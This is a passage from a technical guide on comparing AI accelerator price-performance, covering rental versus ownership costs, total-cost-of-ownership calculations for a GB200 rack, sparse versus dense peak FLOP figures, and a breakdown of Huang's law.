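Performance per dollar rose 15% from early 2025 to October, then fell 28% in five months as rental prices rose. SemiAnalysis attributes the higher prices to demand from AI agents and from image and video generation. Memory prices had also risen, which made servers more expensive and led some operators to delay or abandon new clusters.

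The composite index hardly changed between October and March, although contract prices rose 38%. One likely reason is that providers often leave posted on-demand prices unchanged for long periods, so a shortage first appears as a lack of available chips. On-demand H100s had sold out by February. An analyst who relied on posted prices would have missed the shortage and used a price at which few customers could rent chips.

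A developer who rents chips does experience the 28% fall, because the same budget buys less computing. In a study of chip technology, however, the fall is an error, and its effect on measured annual growth shrinks as the sample gets longer. A 38% rise in rents at the end of a two-year sample cuts measured growth from 49% a year to 27%, just as the 38% server premium did in the purchase-price example. At the end of a ten-year sample, the same rise would cut it only to 44%.

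Rents and purchase prices can also give different trends for the same chip. The midpoint rent for a one-year H100 contract fell from $3.05 in the first half of 2023 to $1.95 in the first half of 2025, which raised performance per dollar by 56%. The purchase price in Epoch AI's data also fell between 2023 and 2025, but this raised performance per dollar by only 15%.

Comparing the rental prices of two chips on the same date removes the effect of a shortage to the extent that it affects both prices equally. It does not correct for customers wanting one chip much more than the other, or for providers adding a larger margin to one of them.

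### GB200 NVL72 against AMD's MI355X

The choice of price can greatly affect a comparison between Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 and AMD's MI355X. In one widely quoted result, the GB200 has 3.1 times the performance per dollar of the MI355X, based on prices of $16.00 per GPU-hour for the GB200 and $8.60 for the MI355X. Signal65 took both prices from Oracle's price list because it found no other cloud company that publicly listed both chips.

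Oracle's announcement of the MI355X gives the price as "$8.60 per hour" at the end of a description of an eight-GPU machine. The price must be per GPU, because if it covered the whole machine, each GPU would rent for $1.08 an hour, less than the $1.50 an hour that SemiAnalysis estimates it costs a hyperscaler to own one.

Signal65 took its speeds from SemiAnalysis' InferenceMAX benchmark, using data from December 2025. Running the language model DeepSeek-R1 at 25 tokens per second for each user, the GB200 produced 5.85 times as many tokens per GPU as the MI355X. The advantage per dollar is the ratio of the speeds divided by the ratio of the prices:

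5.85 / (16.00 / 8.60) = 3.1

SemiAnalysis' *GLM 5/5.1 — GB200 NVL72 vs MI355X Performance per Dollar* gives hourly ownership costs for a hyperscaler, based on pricing surveys from July 2026. Using these costs with the same speeds raises the GB200's advantage to 4.7-fold.

| Price basis | GB200 | MI355X | Price ratio | GB200's advantage per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle's list prices | $16.00 | $8.60 | 1.86 | 3.1 times |
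| CoreWeave's list price for the GB200, Oracle's for the MI355X | $10.50 | $8.60 | 1.22 | 4.8 times |
| Hyperscaler's cost of ownership | $1.86 | $1.50 | 1.24 | 4.7 times |

The result depends only on the ratio of the two prices, so halving both would change nothing. Using rental prices instead of ownership costs does change the ratio, because Oracle's list price is 8.6 times the estimated ownership cost for the GB200 and 5.7 times for the MI355X. Negotiated discounts can change it too. If Oracle discounted only the GB200, by 30%, the GB200's advantage would rise from 3.1-fold to 4.5-fold.

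The second row of the table is close to the ownership result only by coincidence. It compares CoreWeave's price for the GB200 with Oracle's price for the MI355X, so it also captures any general difference between the two companies' prices.

The ownership calculation combines speeds from December 2025 with costs from July 2026, which is a weakness because software updates can change relative speeds within weeks. On another model, gpt-oss-120B, Signal65 found that Nvidia's B200 was 1.4 times as fast as the MI355X in late October 2025 and nearly three times as fast in early December.

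A customer paying Oracle's list prices should use the 3.1-fold figure, and a hyperscaler buying its own hardware should use one closer to 4.7. *InferenceMAX™* (Chen, Patel and Nishball, 2025) accounts for such differences by calculating separate costs for three groups: hyperscalers and leading AI labs that own their chips, neoclouds that own theirs, and customers who rent for three years and pay 25% upfront.

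The GB200 delivers more performance per dollar than the MI355X at every price used here because it is so much faster. With a smaller speed advantage, the choice of price could reverse the ranking. If the GB200 were 1.5 times as fast as the MI355X, it would deliver 21% more performance per dollar at the ownership costs and 19% less at Oracle's list prices.

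## Calculating total cost of ownership

An analyst has to calculate the hourly cost of accelerators a company owns from what the company spends on buying and running them, because it pays no rent. *A Survey of End-to-End Modeling for Distributed DNN Training* (2025) defines total cost of ownership (TCO) as capital expenditure plus operating expenditure over a system's lifetime. Capital expenditure covers the computing hardware, network, building, power delivery and cooling. Operating expenditure covers electricity, staff, maintenance and software licenses.

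### The formula

The purchase price has to become a yearly cost before an analyst can add it to the electricity bill. The usual method is an annuity, the equal yearly payment that would repay the price with interest over the hardware's life:

annual capital charge = K × r / (1 − (1 + r)^−n)

The yearly capital cost of hardware is rK / (1 − (1 + r)^−n), where K is the purchase price, r is the yearly cost of capital (the return that lenders and shareholders require) and n is the hardware's life in years. At 6% over four years, each $1 million of hardware costs $289,000 a year. Dividing the price by four would give $250,000 and leave out the return on capital.

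If the owner expects to sell the hardware for S at the end, the yearly charge falls by S × r / ((1 + r)^n − 1). The hourly cost is then

cost per chip-hour in use = (annual capital charges + annual running costs) / (chips × 8,760 × share of hours in use)

*A Unified Metric Architecture for AI Infrastructure* (2025) also divides by the hours delivered to workloads. Some analysts divide by all the hours in the year instead, which gives a lower figure for the same machine.

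The cost of capital and the running costs must both be in constant dollars or both in nominal dollars. With 3% inflation, a 6% return in constant dollars equals about 9.2% in nominal dollars.

### Inputs for a GB200 rack

The example below prices one GB200 NVL72 rack, with its 72 GPUs, for a large cloud company.

*H100 vs GB200 NVL72 Training Benchmarks* (Patel and Nishball, 2025) estimates that in August 2025 a typical hyperscaler paid $3.1 million for a GB200 NVL72 rack, or $3.9 million including networking, storage and other items. The cost of these extras depends on the cluster's design. *AI Neocloud Playbook and Anatomy* (Patel and Nishball, 2024) estimates that an H100 cluster built to Nvidia's reference design cost about $318,000 per eight-GPU server before storage in 2024, compared with $283,000 for Patel and Nishball's own design. It also advises cloud companies to decline Nvidia's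 cluster management software, which had a list price of $4,500 per GPU per year and would add $0.51 to the cost of every GPU-hour.

**Building and cooling.** Epoch AI estimates that a large AI data center costs $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, with $30 billion for computing hardware and $14 billion for everything else. At $30 million of hardware per megawatt, a $3.9 million rack uses 130 kilowatts, and its share of the other costs is $1.82 million. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, gives a similar power figure. It puts OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, at about 100,000 GB200 chips and just over 200 megawatts, or roughly 144 kilowatts for every 72 chips.

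The rack's electricity bill depends on its maximum power, its average load, the price of electricity and power usage effectiveness (PUE), the ratio of the whole site's power to that of its computing equipment. Epoch AI's cost model of a one-gigawatt site uses a 71% load, a PUE of 1.14 and 8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour, which puts the bill at $77,000 a year. *Rethinking Network Topologies for Cost-Effective Mixture-of-Experts LLM Serving* (2026) multiplies the equipment's rated power by PUE and price without adjusting for load. That method would make the bill 41% higher here.

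**Staff, maintenance and other costs.** Public figures are scarce, which is partly why *Rethinking Network Topologies for Cost-Effective Mixture-of-Experts LLM Serving* leaves out real estate and facility maintenance. The example assumes 2% of the hardware price a year, or $78,000, which is its weakest input.

**Cost of capital and useful life.** Phillips-Robins and colleagues assume that big technology companies have a cost of capital of about 6% in constant dollars and replace their chips every four years. The example uses the same figures and assumes the chips have no resale value. It spreads the cost of the building over 12 years, the operating period in their model.

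| Item | Basis | Cost per year | Cost per GPU-hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rack, network and storage | $3.9 million, 4 years, 6% | $1,126,000 | $1.78 |
| Building and cooling | $1.82 million, 12 years, 6% | $217,000 | $0.34 |
| Electricity | 105 kW on average, 8.34 cents per kWh | $77,000 | $0.12 |
| Staff, maintenance and other | 2% of hardware price | $78,000 | $0.12 |
| Total | | $1,497,000 | $2.37 |

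The last column counts every hour of the year. If customers or the owner's teams use the GPUs 70% of the time, as Phillips-Robins and colleagues assume, each hour of use costs $3.39.

Two other estimates are close to the $2.37. Patel and Nishball used $1.42 per GPU-hour for the H100 in August 2025 and put the GB200's TCO at about 1.6 times as much, which gives $2.27. Epoch AI's model gives $8.5 million per megawatt per year, or $1.75 per GPU-hour for a 130-kilowatt rack, but it spreads the cost of the servers over a longer life. With a three-year life, its figure rises to about $2.68, compared with $2.90 in the example for the same life.

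This agreement supports the method more than the inputs. The example's rack price comes from SemiAnalysis, where Patel and Nishball work. Epoch AI also takes its server and network costs from SemiAnalysis, and Phillips-Robins and colleagues take their base capital costs from Epoch AI. An error in SemiAnalysis's rack price would therefore affect all of these estimates.

### Failures and lost hours

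Hardware failures add repair costs and waste hours the owner has already paid for. Patel and Nishball reported in 2024 that a cluster of 512 H100s run by a top operator typically went seven days between failures. If each failure sets a training job back by one hour, the job loses 0.6% of its time.

Larger jobs lose more computing time to failures, because one failure can stop every chip in the job. If failures rise in proportion to the number of GPUs, a job on 16,384 H100s stops every 5.25 hours. If each stop wastes an hour, the cluster loses 19% of its computing time.

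New systems can be less reliable than older ones. According to Patel and Nishball, even the most advanced operators could not yet run very large training jobs on the GB200 NVL72 in August 2025, partly because the copper connections inside the rack were unreliable. An analyst can account for this lost time by lowering the share of hours that the hardware is assumed to be in use.

### Which inputs matter most

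The next table changes one input at a time and leaves the others at their original values.

| Change | Cost per GPU-hour in use | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| Original example, 70% of hours in use | $3.39 | |
| 50% of hours in use | $4.75 | +40% |
| 90% of hours in use | $2.64 | −22% |
| Three-year life | $4.15 | +22% |
| Six-year life | $2.64 | −22% |
| 10% cost of capital | $3.74 | +10% |
| 3% cost of capital | $3.14 | −7% |
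| Resale at 20% of the hardware price | $2.99 | −12% |
| Electricity price doubled | $3.57 | +5% |
| Electricity price halved | $3.30 | −3% |

Utilization and useful life matter most. Doubling the price of electricity adds only as much to the cost as a drop in utilization from 70% to 67%. A less efficient building adds even less. The cost rises by about 2% if the PUE goes from 1.14 to 1.56, which *A Survey of End-to-End Modeling for Distributed DNN Training* gives as the 2024 world average.

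The cost of capital varies widely between owners. It is lowest for hyperscalers and highest for new, small cloud companies. An older SemiAnalysis estimate gives a cost of $1.525 per H100-hour for a relatively poor operator that borrows at 13%. After subtracting 3% inflation, that rate is close to the one in the 10% row above.

Phillips-Robins and colleagues also find that electricity prices matter less than many policymakers assume. In their model of a 100-megawatt US site worth roughly $10 billion over its life, doubling the electricity price costs $441 million, while opening a year late costs $543 million. Their measure includes revenue, so these figures are not comparable with the percentages in the table. A TCO calculation that begins when the chips start running omits the cost of delay.

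Electricity's small share of TCO also affects how owners should run their chips. *Wattlytics* (2026), a planning tool for GPU clusters, links each GPU's clock speed to its power use and output and to the cluster's TCO. If a lower clock speed cut output by 10% and electricity use by 20%, the owner in the GB200 example would save $0.02 per GPU-hour but lose output that cost $0.24 to produce. Slowing the chips would make sense only if it let the owner fit more of them into a site with limited power.

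### Useful life and depreciation

Epoch AI bases its server lifespans partly on the depreciation periods that companies publish. Depreciation is an accounting rule for spreading the cost of a purchase over several years. It doesn't determine how long the owner will use the chip, and SemiAnalysis' *AI Cloud TCO Model* has separate inputs for the accounting period and the GPU's physical life. Depreciation also excludes the cost of capital, so spreading the price of the GB200 hardware evenly over four years gives $1.55 per GPU-hour, 13% less than the annuity.

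A TCO model should end a chip's life when the chip no longer earns more than it costs to run, or when a newer chip would make better use of its space and power. The first condition suggests a long life. Electricity, staff and maintenance cost only $0.24 per GPU-hour in the GB200 example, while one-year H100 contracts were renting for over $2 in March 2026, more than three years after the chip's release. However, the shortage had pushed those rents up, and they could fall before the chips wear out.

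The second condition can end a chip's life much sooner where power is scarce. In early tests by the cloud company CoreWeave, a rack of Nvidia's Rubin chips produced nearly twice as many tokens per megawatt as a GB300 rack when serving each user at moderate speed (Ibarra, Shan and Nishball, 2026, *Vera Rubin NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72?*). An owner with no spare power might replace working chips to get that gain.

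Analysts disagree about what hardware lifetime to assume. SemiAnalysis dismissed CoreWeave's proposed eight years as "utter nonsense", and in October 2025 it assumed four years in its own published costs. Epoch AI estimates that its one-gigawatt site would cost about $13 billion a year if the computing equipment lasted three years and $7 billion if it lasted seven. Because the assumed lifetime affects the annual cost this much, an estimate should give results for at least two lifetimes.

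### SemiAnalysis's hourly costs

SemiAnalysis publishes the most widely used ownership costs alongside its inference benchmark. The figures below, from July 2026, are for an owner that buys at the volume of a large hyperscaler. The last column divides each cost by the H100's to show how fast a chip must be, relative to an H100, to deliver the same performance per dollar.

| Chip | Designer | Cost per chip-hour | Break-even speed (H100 = 1) |
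|---|---|---|---|
| RTX PRO 6000 | Nvidia | $0.68 | 0.58 |
| MI300X | AMD | $0.95 | 0.81 |
| TPU v7 | Google | $1.03 | 0.88 |
| MI325X | AMD | $1.10 | 0.94 |
| H100 | Nvidia | $1.17 | 1.00 |
| H200 | Nvidia | $1.22 | 1.04 |
| Jalapeño | OpenAI | $1.47 | 1.26 |
| MI355X | AMD | $1.50 | 1.28 |
| B200 | Nvidia | $1.73 | 1.48 |
| GB200 | Nvidia | $1.86 | 1.59 |
| B300 | Nvidia | $2.26 | 1.93 |
| GB300 | Nvidia | $2.31 | 1.97 |
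| VR200 (Rubin) | Nvidia | $3.61 | 3.09 |

The TPU v7 has 2.3 times the H100's peak FP8 speed and costs 12% less per hour, so it offers 2.6 times as many peak operations per dollar. SemiAnalysis does not specify whether the TPU's hourly cost of $1.03 is Google's own cost or an outside buyer's.

According to the outline SemiAnalysis has disclosed, its *AI Cloud TCO Model* adds up the costs of servers, networking, colocation (rented data center space), power and capital. Chen and colleagues say that colocation and electricity typically make up less than 20% of the total, and that chip designers' profit margins are the largest part. In the GB200 example, the building and electricity also account for just under 20%.

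SemiAnalysis's detailed inputs are proprietary. It sells the model as an Excel workbook, separately from its newsletter, and buyers can change assumptions such as the debt mix, depreciation period and operating life. Everyone else sees only the hourly totals and a few of the inputs. Epoch AI publishes its spreadsheet with links to sources, and Phillips-Robins and colleagues offer access to theirs on request.

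Outsiders can still check the totals against other figures, and two of the totals raise questions. The first is the GB200's $1.86 per GPU-hour. At the August 2025 price, the hardware alone costs $1.55 per GPU-hour over four years, which leaves $0.31 for the return on capital, building, electricity and maintenance. In the example, those items cost $0.83. SemiAnalysis may have assumed a cheaper rack, a longer life or a resale value. A six-year life alone would lower the example's total to $1.85, but other combinations of changes would bring it equally close to $1.86.

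The H200's cost is also puzzling because it is only $0.05 an hour above the H100's. Discounted at 6% a year over four years, that corresponds to a price difference of about $1,500, but Epoch AI estimates the difference at about $4,000.

The totals also change over time. SemiAnalysis's H100 figure fell from $1.42 in August 2025 to $1.17 in July 2026, although the two may describe different types of buyer. Using the later figure raises the H100's performance per dollar by 21% with no change in the chip. Totals differ slightly even within a month. For example, Ibarra and colleagues use $1.84 for the GB200, $2.36 for the GB300 and $3.57 for Rubin. An analyst should take all the costs in a comparison from the same table.

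### Performance per TCO and per purchase dollar

A chip with the best performance per purchase dollar may be a poor choice if it needs a lot of power, cooling or networking. *In-Datacenter Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit*, by Google's chip designers (Jouppi et al., 2017), called total cost of ownership (TCO) the best cost measure for a data center. Google would not publish its costs, so the paper used performance per watt as a substitute, because power use and TCO tend to rise together. *Ten Lessons From Three Generations Shaped Google's TPUv4i* (Jouppi et al., 2021) advised designers to aim for performance per TCO instead of performance per dollar of capital cost.

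The GB200 example shows how much a designer should be willing to spend to save power. Each watt of server power requires $14 of data center construction, which works out to $1.67 a year, and uses $0.59 of electricity a year. Saving that $2.26 a year for four years has a present value of about $7.80 when the chip is bought, so a 100-watt saving justifies a price increase of up to $780. That is 2% of a GB200's estimated price of $37,000 but 6.5% of the $12,000 that Epoch AI estimates Google pays for a TPU v7, so relative to chip price, saving power matters more to Google than to Nvidia's customers.

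Performance per watt is a poor substitute for performance per TCO when comparing chips from different companies, because differences in the designers' profit margins can easily affect TCO more than differences in power do. AMD's MI355X is rated at 1,400 watts and Nvidia's B200 at 1,000, yet the MI355X costs 13% less per hour in SemiAnalysis's table.

Switching from purchase price to TCO can also change the measured gain from one generation to the next. At Patel and Nishball's server prices from August 2025, a GB200 costs 1.8 times as much per GPU as an H100. Its peak FP8 speed is 2.5 times as high, so performance per purchase dollar rises 38%. Its TCO is only 1.6 times as high, so performance per dollar of TCO rises 56%. In *Nvidia Blackwell Perf TCO Analysis*, Patel and Nishball (2024) judged that the previous generation, the H100, had improved little on the A100 in performance per dollar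 of TCO because Nvidia had raised the price so much.

### When TCO changes a trend

Performance per dollar of TCO and performance per purchase dollar grow at the same rate if the chip's price stays a constant share of TCO. For Nvidia GPUs, this share appears to have been growing. In an MIT study, Del Sozzo and colleagues found that release prices rose 14.8% a year from 2007 to 2025, while rated power rose only 4.6%. Performance per watt therefore grew faster than performance per purchase dollar. Among each year's best-performing GPUs, price rose 22.7% a year and power 8.6%.

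Projecting the GB200 example backward shows how much this could matter. Suppose hardware costs grew 14.8% a year over the past ten years, while building and electricity costs grew 4.6% a year, in line with rated power. Leaving out staff and maintenance, hardware's share of TCO would have risen from 60% to 79%, and TCO per GPU would have grown 11.7% a year, more slowly than the purchase price. FP16 performance per TCO dollar would then have grown about 45% a year, compared with 41% for performance per purchase dollar. Using TCO instead of purchase price would therefore shorten the doubling time from 2.0 years to 1.9, a small change compared with others in this field.

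Recent generations give mixed evidence on whether hardware's share is still rising:

- From the H100 to the GB200, chip power rose from 700 to 1,200 watts, a factor of 1.7. Patel and Nishball put the increase in capital cost per GPU at 1.6 to 1.7 times, so hardware cost and chip power rose almost equally.
- Ibarra and colleagues find that Rubin's advantage over Blackwell is slightly smaller per dollar of TCO than per megawatt. TCO per megawatt must therefore have risen, which fits a growing hardware share.
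- Phillips-Robins and colleagues compared trends in performance per watt and performance per dollar using Epoch AI's data. They found that the two roughly cancel out, with high uncertainty, which implies a fairly stable hardware cost per megawatt.

The MIT sample may understate how fast GPU power draw is now growing. Del Sozzo and colleagues note that standard PCIe cards can draw only about 300 watts, and that 60 of their 102 GPUs are rated between 200 and 300 watts. Nvidia's current flagships use other designs and draw far more. The long-run data support a rising hardware share, but they are a weak basis for predicting that it will keep rising over the next few generations.

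Changing a TCO model's assumptions from one chip to the next can affect a trend more than any of this. Suppose performance per TCO grows 49% a year for two years, but an analyst assumes a six-year life for the first chip and a four-year life for the second. With the GB200 example's costs, measured growth falls to 31% a year. A study of chip technology should therefore use the same life, cost of capital and utilization for every chip.

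## Choosing among peak performance figures: number format and sparsity

After estimating a cost, the analyst must choose which performance figure to divide by it. Nvidia's specification sheet for its Rubin GPU lists seven peak speeds, from 33 trillion FLOP/s (TFLOP/s) in FP64, a 64-bit format for scientific simulation, to 50,000 TFLOP/s in FP4. Because the chip's cost is the same in each case, this choice can change its calculated price-performance by a factor of about 1,500.

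### How designers calculate a peak

Chip designers calculate peak performance from the design instead of measuring it:

peak = processing units × operations per unit per cycle × clock speed

Chu, Patel and Nishball (2026), in *Vera Rubin*, give the inputs for Rubin. The GPU has 224 streaming multiprocessors, the blocks that contain its arithmetic units. In each clock cycle, a block can perform 32,768 multiply-accumulate steps in FP4. Each step counts as two operations, a multiplication and an addition. The clock runs at 2.38 billion cycles per second, so

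224 × 32,768 × 2 × 2.38 × 10^9 = 3.5 × 10^16 FLOP/s

That is 35,000 TFLOP/s, 3.5 times the peak of the GB200. The gain comes from 1.4 times as many blocks, twice as many operations per block and a 25% faster clock. In FP16, Nvidia did not double the operations per block, so the formula gives 1.75 times the GB200's peak. Nvidia's stated figure is only 1.6 times, which suggests that Nvidia rounded it down or assumed a lower clock speed.

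These peaks are optimistic because, as Del Sozzo and colleagues note, Nvidia calculates them using the boost clock, which a GPU can sustain only for a limited time. Under a heavy load the chip soon exceeds its rated power, heats up and slows down. If Rubin's clock fell to 2.0 GHz, its maximum performance would be 29,000 TFLOP/s.

Figures for whole data centers can have the same problem. Nvidia rates a 100-megawatt site with 40,000 Rubin GPUs at 1.4 × 10^21 FLOP/s in dense FP4, which is exactly 40,000 times the peak of one GPU. But 100 megawatts is 2,500 watts per GPU, which must also power the site's other processors, networking and cooling, and Chu and colleagues report that a Rubin GPU can draw 2,300 watts by itself. The GPUs would probably have to run at a lower power setting, and therefore below their peak.

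### The jump from tensor cores

An ordinary GPU core performs one multiply-accumulate step per cycle. Tensor cores, which Nvidia introduced in 2017 with the V100, multiply small matrices instead. The first version could multiply two 4×4 matrices and add a third in one cycle, the equivalent of 64 multiply-accumulate steps. This speeds up AI models because their computation consists largely of matrix multiplications.

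A performance series jumps when it switches from ordinary cores to tensor cores. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that hardware support for FP16 in 2016 and tensor cores in 2017 together raised the peak FP16 speed of Nvidia's best GPUs roughly tenfold. The timing of the jump depends on the format and the company. Nvidia's tensor cores did not support 32-bit formats until 2020, the year AMD introduced its own matrix units. In 2017 Nvidia's V100 had 5.1 times the peak FP16 speed of AMD's best data-center GPU, but by 2025 AMD's best was 12% faster than Nvidia's.

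Del Sozzo and colleagues include the jump because a chip designer can give up one kind of core to make room for more of the other. That is reasonable for measuring past progress in AI hardware, but a forecast should take into account that the switch to tensor cores happened only once. A tenfold gain spread evenly over the 18 years of their data adds about 14% a year to the growth rate.

Using tensor-core speeds for some chips and ordinary-core speeds for others of the same age is a mistake. It is easy to make because the TechPowerUp database mainly lists ordinary-core speeds for Nvidia's GPUs. For Rubin, Nvidia lists 130 TFLOP/s in FP32 on ordinary cores and 2,000 TFLOP/s in TF32 on tensor cores. Some of that 15-fold difference comes from lower precision, because TF32 covers the same range of values as FP32 but rounds them about as coarsely as FP16.

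### How 2:4 sparsity doubles the stated speed

Since 2020, Nvidia's tensor cores have also been able to skip some multiplications by zero. Suppose four consecutive weights (parameters that the model multiplies by its inputs) are 0.9, 0, −0.4 and 0. A dense calculation multiplies all four by the matching inputs, although two of the products are zero. In sparse mode, the chip stores only 0.9 and −0.4, each with a 2-bit index that records its position. It uses the indexes to select the two matching inputs and performs only two multiplications.

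The chip can therefore process two groups of four in the time it would otherwise need for one. The sparse figure is twice the dense figure because it counts all eight multiplications, including the four that the chip skipped. For the H100, *NVIDIA GTC 2025* (Patel, Xie and Nishball, 2025) gives 989 TFLOP/s in dense FP16 and 1,979 with sparsity, "which no one uses".

Few models meet the 2:4 condition naturally, because trained weights are rarely exactly zero. Developers have to prune the model, usually by setting the less important half of each group to zero, and pruning can badly damage its accuracy. Qin (2026), in *Is 2:4 Sparsity Still Worth It?*, tested the language model Llama-3.1-8B in FP8 on 250 grade-school math problems:

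| Version of the model | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| Dense | 55% |
| Pruned, not retrained | 3% |
| Pruned, retrained on 1 billion tokens | 31% |
| Pruned, retrained on 13 billion tokens | 63% |

The last version came from another team, which trained on different data. With so few problems, its lead over the dense model could be due to chance. Long retraining can thus restore accuracy, but it adds to the cost. Microsoft Research's *SlideSparse* reports a similar loss on another model, Qwen3, whose reasoning accuracy fell from 54% to 15% after pruning. Removing only a quarter of the weights preserved accuracy, but Nvidia's hardware doesn't directly support that pattern.

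Accuracy losses can be smaller on easier tests. PyTorch reported that a version of LLaMA-3-8B with 4-bit weights and 2:4 sparsity averaged 66.8 on four multiple-choice tests, compared with 70.7 for the original.

Even a model suited to sparsity rarely runs twice as fast. Qin found that adding sparsity to FP8 sped up the main matrix multiplications by 1.3 to 1.7 times, depending on the GPU. For a complete model on an H100, the gain was 27% when processing prompts and 16% to 18% when generating text. *SpenseGPT* (2026) reported speedups of up to 2 times on a B200 when the chip processed many tokens at once, but with few tokens the sparse version was sometimes slower than the dense one.

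A shorter number format is usually a better way to gain speed than sparsity. On an H100, the sparse FP16 peak equals the dense FP8 peak, but Qin found that sparse FP16 ran at 74% of dense FP8's speed and introduced at least five times as much error. Sparsity is therefore most useful in the shortest format a chip supports. On Blackwell that format is FP4, but the hardware requires a stricter sparsity pattern for it, in which weights are kept or dropped in adjacent pairs. After retraining on 1 billion tokens, Qin's model with this pattern solved 13% of the math problems, compared with 46% for dense FP4.

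Developers have made little use of 2:4 sparsity. In 2026 the maintainers of vLLM, a popular program for running language models, removed support for it because few people relied on it. Chu and colleagues report that AMD dropped it from the MI355X's 8-, 6- and 4-bit formats to save space on the chip. An analyst should use dense figures unless the models have been pruned and retrained, and even then should use a measured speedup instead of assuming a factor of two.

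### What Nvidia's Blackwell and Rubin sheets count

Halving a sparse figure no longer always gives the dense one. Nvidia's sheet for the DGX B300, a server with eight GPUs, lists 144,000 TFLOP/s in FP4 with sparsity and 108,000 without. The ratio is 1.33 rather than 2 because Nvidia raised the dense speed of the B300 by half and left the sparse speed unchanged, so halving the sparse figure would understate the dense one by a third. For FP8, the same sheet lists a single figure, 72,000 TFLOP/s. According to a footnote in Nvidia's datasheet, this figure is sparse and the dense one is half as high.

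The table gives peak performance per GPU in TFLOP/s. The B200 and B300 figures are for the versions in eight-GPU servers, which are about 10% slower than the versions in GB200 and GB300 racks.

| GPU | FP16, dense | FP8, dense | FP4, dense | FP4, sparse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 989 | 1,979 | – | – |
| B200 | 2,250 | 4,500 | 9,000 | 18,000 |
| B300 | 2,250 | 4,500 | 13,500 | 18,000 |
| Rubin | 4,000 | 17,500 | 35,000 | 50,000 |

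The B300 is also an exception to the rule that halving the number of bits doubles the speed. Its dense FP4 peak is three times its dense FP8 peak. Del Sozzo and colleagues give the ratio as 3.1 because they use a rounded FP4 figure of 14,000. The sparse figures don't show this exception, since the FP4 peak of 18,000 is exactly twice the FP8 peak of 9,000.

Nvidia made room for the extra FP4 units by removing many of the B300's FP64 units, according to Patel and colleagues. It also cut back 8-bit integer arithmetic (INT8). The cloud company DataCrunch lists 4,500 trillion INT8 operations per second for the B200 and 150 trillion for the B300. A series that used INT8 throughout would show performance falling 97% from the B200 to the B300.

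Rubin's sheet labels the 50,000 "NVFP4 inference" and the 35,000 "NVFP4 training", NVFP4 being Nvidia's version of FP4. Footnotes identify the first figure as sparse and the second as dense, although the labels suggest that the chip is faster at inference. In March 2025, Patel and colleagues described 50,000 as Rubin's dense peak. Six months later, *Another Giant Leap* (Patel, Nishball and Chen, 2025) gave 50,000 as the sparse peak and 33,300 as the dense one. A dataset that still contains the March figure overstates Rubin's dense peak of 35,000 by 43%.

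Mixing sparse and dense figures also exaggerates progress between generations. Nvidia can advertise a fivefold gain over the GB200 by comparing Rubin's sparse 50,000 with the GB200's dense 10,000. The gain is 3.5-fold when both figures are dense and 2.5-fold when both are sparse.

Rubin's sparsity may prove more useful than that of earlier chips because the hardware looks for values to skip while the model runs. ServeTheHome's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72 Rack at Hot Chips 2026* (2026) reports Nvidia's claims that most models need no changes and that accuracy stays close to dense FP4's. It also describes the chip as skipping near-zero values as well as true zeros, which can alter the model's results. Chu and colleagues had expected it to skip only true zeros, which would leave the results unchanged.

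One use of sparsity is in attention, the step in which a language model weighs earlier tokens against one another. Nvidia describes compressing the attention scores into a 2:4 pattern. In Qin's tests, keeping the two largest of every four scores often compared well with shorter number formats at finding information in long texts, but it was never significantly better than them on math problems. Chu and colleagues warn that the 50,000 figure may be "purely marketing". The 35,000 figure is the one to compare with other chips' dense peaks.

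### Taking Huang's law apart

The best-known claim about GPU progress combines several of these choices. At a trade show in June 2024, Jensen Huang put Nvidia's AI computing speed at 19 TFLOP/s for the Pascal generation in 2016 and 20,000 TFLOP/s for Blackwell, as IoT World Today reported. That is about a 1,050-fold gain in eight years, or a doubling every 0.8 years. The name "Huang's law" is older. NVIDIA's *Heeding Huang's Law* credits it to the magazine IEEE Spectrum and describes a 1,000-fold gain over ten years, which implies a doubling every 1.0 years.

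The 2024 comparison is between the P100's FP16 speed and the B200's sparse FP4 speed. The Next Platform's *Nvidia Unfolds GPU, Interconnect Roadmaps Out To 2027* (2024) divided the gain by four to remove the effect of the shorter format and got 263-fold, which still includes the doubling from sparsity. The table shows the gain with each factor removed in turn.

| Comparison | Gain in eight years | Yearly growth | Doubling time |
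|---|---|---|---|
| As Huang presented it | 1,053-fold | 139% | 0.8 years |
| Without sparsity (÷2) | 526-fold | 119% | 0.9 years |
| Also in the same format (÷4) | 132-fold | 84% | 1.1 years |
| Also per die (÷2) | 66-fold | 69% | 1.3 years |

The 132-fold gain agrees with a direct comparison in FP16, because 2,500 TFLOP/s for the GPU in a GB200 divided by 19 is 132.

Analysts should divide by two again for Blackwell's second die if they are studying how much faster a single die has become, because the second die is extra hardware. They should not make this adjustment in a study of price-performance, since the price of the package already includes both dies. Even the 66-fold gain includes the effect of introducing tensor cores.

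Huang's figures also leave out price. The Next Platform puts the P100's launch price at about $5,000 and Blackwell's expected price at $35,000 to $40,000, about 7.5 times as much. Dividing the 132-fold gain in dense FP16 performance by 7.5 gives an 18-fold gain in performance per dollar, which is 43% a year, or a doubling every 1.9 years. This is close to the 41% a year that Del Sozzo and colleagues found across many more GPUs.

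### When shorter formats should count

Removing the whole factor of four for number format is too strict if developers run their models in fewer bits. On a chip that runs FP8 twice as fast as FP16, a developer who switches to FP8 without losing accuracy can do the same work in about half the time, a saving as real as one from a faster clock.

The evidence that models keep their accuracy is stronger for FP8 than for FP4. When Qin converted Llama-3.1-8B from 16 bits to FP8, its perplexity (a measure of how poorly a model predicts text) rose only from 6.31 to 6.36. Its math score fell from 60% to 55%, which could be due to chance. In NVFP4, perplexity rose to 6.98 and the math score fell to 46%, a drop too large to dismiss as chance. These results are for one small model converted after training, and other models may lose less.

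Chip designers are favoring shorter number formats. Nvidia doubled Rubin's operations per block only in FP8 and FP4, and Chu and colleagues take this as a sign that Nvidia expects most AI work to move to those formats. A developer who stays with FP16 gets little benefit from the doubling.

However, gains from shorter formats cannot continue for long. Going from 16 bits to 4 in eight years added 19% a year to the growth in Huang's comparison. A 4-bit number can take only 16 values, and two more halvings would leave a single bit. A forecaster who extends the past growth rate assumes that number formats will keep shrinking, which Del Sozzo and colleagues consider implausible.

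### Three ways to handle number formats

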